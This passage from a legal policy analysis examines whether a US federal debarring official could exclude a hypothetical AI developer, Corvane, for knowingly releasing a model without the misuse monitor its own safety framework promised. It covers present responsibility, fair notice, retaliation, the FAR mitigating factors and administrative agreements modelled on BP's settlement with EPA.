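Corvane's point about its rivals is harder to answer. If anyone could already get the same help elsewhere, the missing monitor may have added little danger. But Corvane itself had decided that this capability was dangerous enough to delay a release. If it later concluded that rival products had made the monitor pointless, the official would expect to find that reasoning in its records, but the safety committee recorded only that the monitor wasn't ready. It is also safer for an official to hold a developer to its own assessment than to make an independent judgment about AI risk, which a court might think the official unqualified to make.

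This reply has limits. Developers often set their thresholds cautiously, so crossing one does not prove that a catastrophe was likely. Many promises in safety frameworks also have little to do with grave harm. For example, a developer that published a test report a month late would have breached its framework, but nobody could sensibly call that a serious or compelling cause for debarment.

### What one breach shows about a company

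Companies, like people, treat voluntary commitments differently from binding ones. Someone who gives up on a resolution to exercise may still repay every loan on time. If Corvane has an excellent record on its contracts, it could argue that this record is a much better guide to how it will treat the government than one decision about a policy it was free to abandon.

The objection is stronger because officials usually assess responsibility by looking at how an organisation has behaved under a government award. For example, in its memorandum on EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, the health department relied partly on information from the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the group's research, to conclude that the group lacked present responsibility (HHS, 2025). In the base version of Corvane's case, the official has no evidence of that kind.

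How much the breach reveals about Corvane depends on why Corvane committed it. Suppose the chief executive had discussed the missing monitor with the safety committee, judged that a two-week gap was tolerable and written down the reasons. An official might think the decision wrong but would learn that Corvane takes its safety findings seriously. If the chief executive had instead written, "It's only our own policy, so no one can make us wait," the message would suggest that Corvane keeps a promise only if somebody can enforce it.

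This attitude is a particular problem when the customer cannot inspect the product. The agency can't tell from a model's answers whether Corvane is logging its data properly, or whether someone has weakened a safeguard since the last update. GSA's AI clause requires contractors to report weakened guardrails, but even that duty depends largely on their willingness to report themselves. A legally binding promise gives the agency limited assurance if it is unlikely to discover a breach.

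The breach is also evidence about Corvane's controls. Under the framework, the committee's finding should have stopped the release, but it did not. If one executive can set aside a safety finding without giving a reason, the official may wonder whether the same executive could set aside a warning about the agency's data. Corvane could rebut this by showing, for example, that a separate security team can block a release and has done so before.

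Inferring a company's general reliability from a single release is the weakest step in the argument. The inference is plausible if the breach was knowing and the company has no good explanation. But an official who didn't find out why the breach happened would be guessing about whether Corvane is reliable in general.

### The connection to federal work

The agency received the model it ordered, and the model worked. Corvane designed the monitor mainly to stop other customers from attacking third parties, not to protect the agency from its own staff. Corvane could therefore argue that the breach was as unrelated to its federal work as a broken promise to plant trees would be.

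That comparison understates the connection. An attacker who buys access to Corvane's model could use it against any network, including the agency's. Someone who stole an agency employee's password could also use the government's account to plan an attack. And the agency bought the same unmonitored model as everyone else, so its users lost whatever protection the monitor would have given them.

Corvane might be eligible for debarment even if the agency had never used that model, since listed causes such as unpaid taxes need not affect the quality of what a contractor sells. Corvane can fairly reply that paying taxes is a legal obligation, and that the catch-all does not make every disappointing fact about a company relevant to its responsibility.

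Much therefore depends on whether the official relies on a defect in one product or a fault in how the company is run. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency can limit an exclusion to particular "divisions, organizational elements, or commodities" if only part of a business did wrong. If one product team at Corvane ignored the release procedure, the official could exclude only that team's models. If the chief executive was at fault, a narrow exclusion would make less sense, because the same person oversees everything Corvane sells to the government.

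### Whether Corvane had fair notice

Wang and colleagues write that voluntary measures "do not come with penalties for noncompliance". A developer that believed this could reasonably be shocked if breaching its own voluntary framework barred it from all new federal contracts.

Courts have taken similar complaints seriously. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside a fine because the company could not have identified the agency's interpretation of its rules with "ascertainable certainty". In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a case about punitive damages, the Supreme Court said that fairness requires notice of both what conduct will be punished and how severe the penalty may be.

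Corvane knew what conduct would break its framework, since it wrote the sentence about the monitor, but it had no notice that a breach could lead to debarment. The government would answer that cases about penalties do not apply because debarment is a decision about whom to do business with. That answer correctly describes the FAR's purpose, but it would be less convincing if the official wrote mostly about what Corvane deserved.

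Agencies could remove most of the objection by announcing their position in advance. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee might advise that a knowing and undisclosed breach of a published safety framework can call a contractor's responsibility into question. That advice would not amend the FAR, but developers that breached their frameworks afterwards could not claim surprise. Without an announcement, the first developer to face debarment on this ground would have a much stronger complaint than later ones, because the first case would serve as a warning to them.

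### What developers might learn from a debarment

Corvane's promise exposed it to debarment because the promise was precise. If an agency debarred Corvane, lawyers at every other developer would have good reason to recommend vaguer wording in their own frameworks. A developer that no law requires to publish a framework might take its framework down.

This would undo some of what researchers have asked for. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. A framework written to that standard would help customers, journalists and regulators, as well as anyone who wanted to debar the company.

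Internal records could also get worse. The best evidence against Corvane comes from its own safety committee. If candid minutes become evidence for debarment, some committees will write less down or ask a lawyer to supervise their discussions in the hope of keeping them confidential. That would make the companies less safe, because their engineers and executives rely on the same records.

The FAR gives officials little guidance on such effects. According to the Congressional Research Service, people sometimes call exclusions under particular statutes "inducement debarments" because Congress designed them to encourage compliance. Exclusion under the FAR is supposed to protect the government. An official who found Corvane untrustworthy would not have to keep buying from it to avoid discouraging other developers from making promises. Nor could the official properly debar Corvane as a lesson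 to those developers after finding little risk in dealing with it.

An official could reduce the damage by basing the case on concealment. If the official stated in the decision that Corvane could have avoided debarment by telling its customers before the release, other developers could leave their precise promises in place and announce any departure from them. A promise is worth less, though, if a developer can escape it with a short notice on its website. That may be acceptable if customers at least find out what they are buying.

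When agencies compare bids, they can also give more credit to a framework with specific safeguards than to one with only a general promise to act responsibly. A developer with a vague framework would then lose sales, which might matter more to it than a small risk of debarment.

### Selective use and retaliation

The broader a cause is, the easier it is to apply unevenly. Suppose two developers skip the same safeguard and an official debars only the one that has displeased the White House. That developer can challenge its debarment. But the Congressional Research Service notes that other contractors generally cannot challenge a decision not to debar a company. A competitor therefore could not force the official to treat both developers alike.

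The dispute over the National Academies lends some support to this worry. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* that the president called for an investigation days after the Academies released a report on climate attribution science. According to the Montana Department of Justice, the attorneys general wrote in the letter invoking the catch-all that each of the three departments had "recently cut wasteful and partisan spending". That might explain why they expected a sympathetic hearing, but it is irrelevant to whether the Academies are responsible. In Legal Planet, Farber describes the administration's attempt to debar Harvard as part of a campaign to punish the university for defending academic freedom.

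In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor when a government terminates its work in retaliation for speech. The contractor hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and had criticised its governing board.

In 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's retaliation claims. In August, a judge in Northern California found that the Pentagon's decision to designate the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim.

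Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning. A company alleging retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that excluding its models was adverse, but ruled against the company on causation.

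The court relied heavily on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it work in 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an article in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic refused, in late February, to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". The defense secretary had mocked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" on social media, but the majority concluded that the dispute was about the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question because she thought the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

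An official who debarred a developer for breaking its framework could use the same reasoning, since releasing a model without a monitor is conduct, not speech. But a similar timeline could also help the developer. If an agency had known about the breach for a year but moved to debar the developer only after its chief executive criticised the president on television, a court could more easily infer that the criticism was the real reason.

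Proof of motive will often be less clear than that. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the decision may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The catch-all could have a similar effect on AI developers. Most of them have probably departed from their frameworks in some small way, so a developer might keep quiet about government policy for fear that an official would look for such a departure.

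The risk of abuse is a good reason to distrust an official who cannot explain why Corvane was chosen, though it does not make Corvane's breach less serious. A careful official would compare the breach with similar conduct by other developers and record why the cases differed. Public criteria issued before anyone knew which company would face them first would protect against abuse even better.

### How different facts would change the answer

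On the base facts, an official could probably defend a finding that the breach met the catch-all cause, because Corvane's chief executive knew about the missing monitor and said nothing. But a court could reasonably disagree, given the lack of precedent and how much the official would have to infer from one release. Different facts could make the finding much easier or much harder to defend.

#### An open amendment before release

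Suppose Corvane deletes the monitor from its framework a week before the release and emails every customer to explain that it now considers the monitor unnecessary. It has broken no promise, so the argument fails at the first step. The official could still say that releasing such a dangerous model was reckless, but could say the same of a developer that had never published a framework.

If Corvane makes the same change at midnight without announcing it, there is still no breach, but the official could argue that Corvane timed the change so that customers would keep relying on the old promise. This case is weaker than one based on an outright breach because the new text was public, but internal messages about the timing could make it much stronger.

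#### A concealed breach

Now suppose Corvane leaves the framework unchanged and the chief executive tells staff not to mention the monitor to customers. The sales team steers the agency away from the subject without saying anything false. The instruction shows that Corvane knew its customers would care, so the company can no longer plausibly describe the release as a routine policy change. Its complaint that it lacked fair notice is also weaker, since a company that hides a decision usually expects someone to object.

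This is the best case for using the catch-all alone. Corvane's conduct gives the government a direct reason to distrust it, but Corvane may not have made the false statement that another cause would require.

#### A repeated breach

A first breach might be an aberration, but if Corvane releases three models in a row without the safeguards it promised, the official can infer that the company does not treat its framework as a limit on what it releases. Repeated breaches could be a compelling cause even if they were only careless, because a company that keeps making the same mistake has not fixed its controls.

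Repeated breaches can also help Corvane if the agency knew of the earlier ones and renewed Corvane's contract anyway, as *Lion Raisins* suggests. A written warning after the second breach would help the agency, because if Corvane ignored it, that would show how the company responds to government concerns.

#### A breach that harms a federal system

Suppose a criminal uses Corvane's model to break into the agency's network and steal personnel files. The official no longer has to argue about potential harm, and the connection to the government is obvious. But the official should establish that the monitor would probably have blocked the criminal's requests, because if the criminal disguised them so well that no monitor could have recognised them, the theft did not result from the breach.

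Harm can also distract from the question of responsibility. If Corvane had installed the monitor on time and it failed because of a defect nobody could reasonably have found, the damage might be just as great, but there would be much less reason to distrust the company and the catch-all would be a poor fit. A theft also does not change how honest the chief executive's decision in April was.

#### A breach ordered by senior executives

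The case for debarment would be stronger if the chief executive had also ordered the committee to change its finding or removed a member who objected. The debarring official could then show that the chief executive was willing to disable a control, which is worse than disregarding it once.

The case would be much weaker if an engineer had released the model early by mistake and the executives had withdrawn it within hours of finding out. An honest mistake is hardly the kind of seriously improper conduct that an official may attribute to the company. The official would mostly learn that Corvane's managers enforce the framework when they discover a breach. A large customer would have little reason to fear dealing with such a company, and the official would have no serious or compelling cause.

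## Whether an official who finds a cause would debar

Even if Corvane's release is a cause for debarment, section 9.406-1 of the FAR does not require the debarring official to debar the company. The official should first consider how serious the conduct was, what the company has done to remedy it, and any mitigating or aggravating factors.

Once the agency has proved a cause, the contractor has to satisfy the official that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. If the cause is a broken contract term, the developer has to explain why the government should still trust it once the official has proved the violation. The catch-all gives the official less of an advantage, because a breach is a cause only if it affects present responsibility. A developer that has fixed its release procedure can therefore cite the fix first to deny that there is a cause and, if that fails,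 to argue against debarment.

### Applying the seventeen factors

Section 9.406-1(a) lists seventeen factors, the last of which is a catch-all for anything else that deserves consideration. The 2025 amendments added seven of the seventeen and directed officials to weigh aggravating factors as well as mitigating ones, according to Maynard Nexsen's *FAR Council Publishes Final Rule to Update Suspension and Debarment Procedures*. The sixteen factors before the catch-all fall into six groups.

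| Group, with the FAR's numbering | What an official would ask about a framework breach |
|---|---|
| Controls (1) | Did the developer have effective standards and controls at the time, or adopt them before any government investigation? |
| Disclosure and cooperation (2–4) | Did it tell the agency promptly, find out why the safeguard was missing, share the results and cooperate? |
| Repair (5–10) | Has it paid what it owes, disciplined those responsible, installed the safeguard and improved its procedures? Has it had time to do so, and do its managers accept that the breach was serious? |
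| Extent and harm (11, 13) | How many releases did the breach affect, how common was such conduct in the company, and what harm did it cause or risk? |
| People (12, 14) | Who planned the breach, how senior were they, and did the company's principals tolerate it? |
| Other authorities (15, 16) | Has another agency excluded the developer, or has it signed an agreement with an agency or a state over similar conduct? |

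Under 9.406-1(b), no factor necessarily decides whether a contractor is presently responsible, and some can count for or against the contractor. If a developer settled with California over misleading safety claims, for example, an official might see a history of wrongdoing, or might conclude that the state was already supervising the developer's efforts to fix the problem.

#### The framework as evidence for and against the developer

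A developer's most obvious evidence of controls is its safety framework. Corvane's tests found the dangerous capability and its safety committee recorded that the monitor was not ready, so the company's system for detecting problems worked, but its system for stopping a release failed. The official may judge whether the controls were "effective" by what happened before April. The April release looks like an exception if the committee had held back two earlier models until their safeguards were ready, but the framework was a weak control if nobody at Corvane had ever delayed a model because of it.

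The committee's record also shows what the chief executive knew, which hurts Corvane under the factors about people. A developer with no framework and no committee would have left less evidence of what its chief executive knew. But it would have no evidence to offer under the first factor, and an official could fairly ask why a company selling such a powerful model had no procedure for releasing it. Having a framework should therefore help or hurt a developer depending on whether its managers usually followed the framework or read its warnings and ignored them.

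A developer gets credit under the first factor only for controls that it had at the time of the breach or adopted before any government investigation. If it rewrites its framework after receiving a notice, the new version can still count as a remedial measure, but an official may wonder whether the developer would have written it without the threat of exclusion.

#### Disclosure, discipline and disputed readings

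The second factor favors a company that reported the conduct to the appropriate government agency in good time. A correction on Corvane's website would probably not be enough, because agency staff might not read it. Sacilotto advises contractors to contact the official first, which can prevent an immediate exclusion. Few seem to do so. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC) counted 37 potential respondents who came forward first in the 2023 fiscal year, based on voluntary reports from nine agencies.

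Corvane's chief executive was responsible for the April release and so cannot credibly investigate it or choose the punishment. The board would have to do both. An official would be right to distrust a report that blamed the engineers who had not finished the monitor, because the committee had told the chief executive that the monitor was unfinished.

A developer that honestly disputes the breach would have trouble with the tenth factor, which is whether management "recognizes, accepts, and understands the seriousness of the misconduct", because a company cannot easily accept the seriousness of something it denies doing. OpenAI, for example, maintained that it had followed its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Sacilotto warns contractors against relying solely on contesting the facts, because an official usually has some reason for concern by the time a case begins. The developer could still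 defend its reading of the framework, but also rewrite the disputed sentence and install the safeguard.

### Outcomes short of full debarment

An official may close a case without excluding anyone, but this seems uncommon. According to ISDC, officials declined 2.8 referrals for every 100 exclusion actions they took in fiscal 2023. That figure leaves out referrals they had put on hold while waiting for more evidence, as they would likely do with a framework case if a state were already suing. ISDC's report for 2023, released on December 31, 2024, was still its latest when Jenner & Block published *Suspension and Debarment FY 2025 by the Numbers*.

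Declining the referral makes sense if the breach was minor, or if the developer has already repaired it and explained it convincingly. But the agency then gets no commitment about the next release.

If the official does not yet know enough to decide, a pre-notice letter is the natural first step. Thirteen agencies sent 97 such letters in fiscal 2023. A letter would have suited the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because the official could have asked for the earlier drafts and staff instructions that might have settled what the framework meant.

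#### Suspension while a lawsuit runs

A suspension requires an immediate need to protect the government, so it is easier to justify while a dangerous model is still running without its safeguard than after the developer has installed the safeguard. The official may consider the mitigating factors when deciding on a suspension but does not have to. Under the FAR, a contractor should present evidence of its repairs promptly once it has reason to know that a cause for suspension exists, even if it has not received a notice.

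A civil suit by a state, such as California's against OpenAI, would probably not extend a suspension under the FAR, but it might under the Nonprocurement Common Rule. That rule's definition of "legal proceeding" includes a civil case to which a state is a party, according to the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An agency that suspended a developer under the rule might therefore be able to keep it excluded until the state's case ended, and the exclusion would also cover FAR contracts.

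This approach has two limits. The Common Rule applies to those who have taken part in grants and similar transactions, or may reasonably be expected to, so a developer that only sells software to agencies could object that the rule does not cover it. The rule also refers to proceedings that begin "at the time of or during" the suspension. If the state had sued months earlier, the developer could argue that the suit did not extend the suspension.

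A simpler way to continue the exclusion under the FAR is for the official to propose debarment before the suspension runs out. The official would then have to prove the cause, perhaps before any court had ruled on the same facts. The developer might not want a quick decision either, because anything it told the official could help the state. ISDC reports that companies and individuals increasingly ask agencies to delay their cases until parallel criminal proceedings end. They remain excluded in the meantime, so a developer that depends on federal sales would lose substantial revenue by staying silent.

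#### Debarring one product or one person

A debarment limited to particular products would be hard to define for an AI developer. An order that named one model would soon be useless, because the developer could replace that model with a successor that had the same capability and lacked the same safeguard. The official could instead exclude every model that crosses the threshold in the developer's framework. But the developer runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed it, so an official who doubted the developer's honesty would be relying on the developer to apply the exclusion.

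The official can also debar an individual. Under 9.406-5, an agency may attribute a company's seriously improper conduct to an officer who took part in it or knew about it. ISDC notes that officials routinely act against individuals when they consider a company. Debarring Corvane's chief executive but not Corvane would fit the facts well if the chief executive alone had overruled an otherwise sound procedure. It would protect the government only if the chief executive also gave up control of the company. If the chief executive stayed in charge, Corvane would be an affiliate of a debarred person, and the official could exclude it too.

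### Administrative agreements

In fiscal 2023, ten agencies signed 47 administrative agreements, settlements that let a contractor avoid exclusion by accepting conditions. According to Sacilotto, these agreements usually last three years, and the company commonly acknowledges that there is cause for exclusion, improves its ethics programme and gives the agency access to its records and employees. Many agencies also require the company to pay for an independent monitor who reports to the agency. Attorney-client privilege does not cover the monitor's work, so the company could not use privilege to keep an unfavourable finding confidential.

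#### BP's agreement with the EPA

EPA's agreement with BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how demanding such terms can be. EPA suspended BP companies in November 2012 and continued the suspensions in July 2013. BP sued that August. In November 2013, two days before the original suspensions were a year old, EPA issued a notice that continued them and proposed debarment. They settled in March 2014. The 16-month exclusion had kept BP from leasing more offshore oil and gas properties and renewing fuel contracts with the military, according to PBS's *Ban lifted, BP can resume work*. The government was soon due to offer more than 40 million acres in the Gulf of Mexico for lease, so BP had a strong reason to accept conditions.

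In the *Administrative Agreement* (2014), EPA and BP recognised that BP's convictions and other listed facts were grounds for debarment. BP's parent company guaranteed that its subsidiaries would meet their obligations. The agreement also incorporated the safety and ethics terms of a criminal court's probation order "as if restated in full", so BP owed those duties to EPA as well as to the court.

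The agreement was to last five years, and BP dropped its lawsuit. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP*, an independent, EPA-approved auditor would review and report on BP's compliance every year, and EPA could take corrective action if BP broke the terms. BP's annual report for 2015 (BP, 2016) included the auditor's findings and a set of "leading and lagging indicators". In industrial safety, lagging indicators count failures, while leading indicators track precautions, such as whether inspections happen on time.

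#### Turning a framework into enforceable duties

An agency could use the same technique with a safety framework. It would attach a dated copy to the agreement and require the developer to follow that copy, even if the developer later published a different version. Before each release, a senior executive would certify that every required safeguard was running. An outside monitor would check the certificate against the server logs and report any discrepancy to the agency. The developer could also report its own indicators, such as the share of requests its misuse monitor had checked and the number of attacks that monitor had missed.

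The agreement would need a procedure for changing the framework, because a safeguard that makes sense today may be obsolete well before three years have passed. Letting the developer amend the framework on its own would defeat the agreement's purpose, but the agency could accept changes that the outside monitor had reviewed and found at least as protective.

The official would depend heavily on that monitor. BP's agreement could draw on safety terms that prosecutors had negotiated and a court had accepted, in an industry the government had regulated for decades. A debarring official who usually handles procurement fraud has no comparable terms for AI, and may have no one on staff who can judge whether a system for detecting misuse works well.

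An official could also overreach by using these agreements to impose safety rules that Congress never passed. The FAR does not prescribe the agreements' terms, and a developer facing exclusion will accept a great deal. Holding Corvane to its own promise about the monitor addresses the reason for doubting the company, but demands for lower capability thresholds or a ban on certain research would be much harder to justify as protection for the government as a customer.

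#### If the developer breaks the agreement

The Common Rule lists breach of an administrative agreement as a cause for debarment, but FAR 9.406-2 does not. Under 2 CFR 180.800(c)(4), an agency may debar a party for violating a "material provision" of a voluntary exclusion agreement or of any other agreement "that resolves a debarment or suspension action". The agency does not have to show that the breach was willful or wait for a court to rule, and adequate evidence of the breach can also support a suspension.

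When drafting the agreement, a careful agency would specify which safeguards are material, so that the developer could not later call a missing one a technicality. It would also make sure that the agreement resolved an "action". If the parties settled after a pre-notice letter but before formal notice, the developer might argue that there was no action to resolve. BP's agreement avoided that argument because EPA had already suspended the companies and proposed to debar them, and the text expressly resolved matters under both the FAR and the Common Rule.

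An official who could not use the Common Rule could still return to the original cause, which the developer would probably have acknowledged. Sacilotto notes that agencies commonly reserve the right to act if a company violates its agreement. The official could also cite the catch-all for the new breach. *Friedler* left open whether breaking an agreement with an agency is a serious or compelling cause, but the argument is much stronger than it would be for a promise on a website, because the developer made this promise to the government, in writing, in return for staying eligible.

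### Corvane's case with disclosure and with concealment

Suppose a member of Corvane's safety committee takes the committee's record to the board four days after the April release. The next morning the company tells the agency and all its other customers that the monitor is missing, and withdraws the model for two weeks, until the monitor is running. The board hires an outside firm to investigate and sends the full report to the debarring official. It also cuts the chief executive's pay and adopts a rule that no one can release a model over the committee's objection.

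The chief executive's seniority and knowledge still count against Corvane, as does the danger during the days the model was available. Nearly everything else favours the company. It disclosed the breach before anyone asked, its board disciplined the person responsible, and the new rule corrects the fault that allowed the release. An official would have little reason to exclude it. The most likely result is a pre-notice letter, a meeting and a decision to take no further action. A more cautious official might ask for a one-year agreement that makes the new release rule binding, because the chief executive is still in charge.

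Now suppose the chief executive tells staff not to mention the monitor to customers. The agency learns about it in September from a former employee and sends a pre-notice letter. Corvane replies that its framework was only ever "aspirational" and sends the committee's minutes for March with two pages missing. Corvane switches the monitor on in October.

The monitor is now running, as it was in the first version, but the official has much less reason to believe that it will stay on. Corvane left its customers exposed for about six months, disciplined nobody and withheld evidence from the agency. Its answer also suggests that its managers do not accept that they did anything serious. Corvane would have great difficulty showing present responsibility, and the official could reasonably propose to debar the whole company.

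Corvane could still avoid full debarment if its board replaced the chief executive, produced the missing pages and asked for an administrative agreement. The official would have good reason to insist on an outside monitor and three years of certified releases. If Corvane then released another model without its promised safeguard, the agency could cite 180.800(c)(4) and would no longer have to argue that breaching a voluntary framework is cause for debarment.
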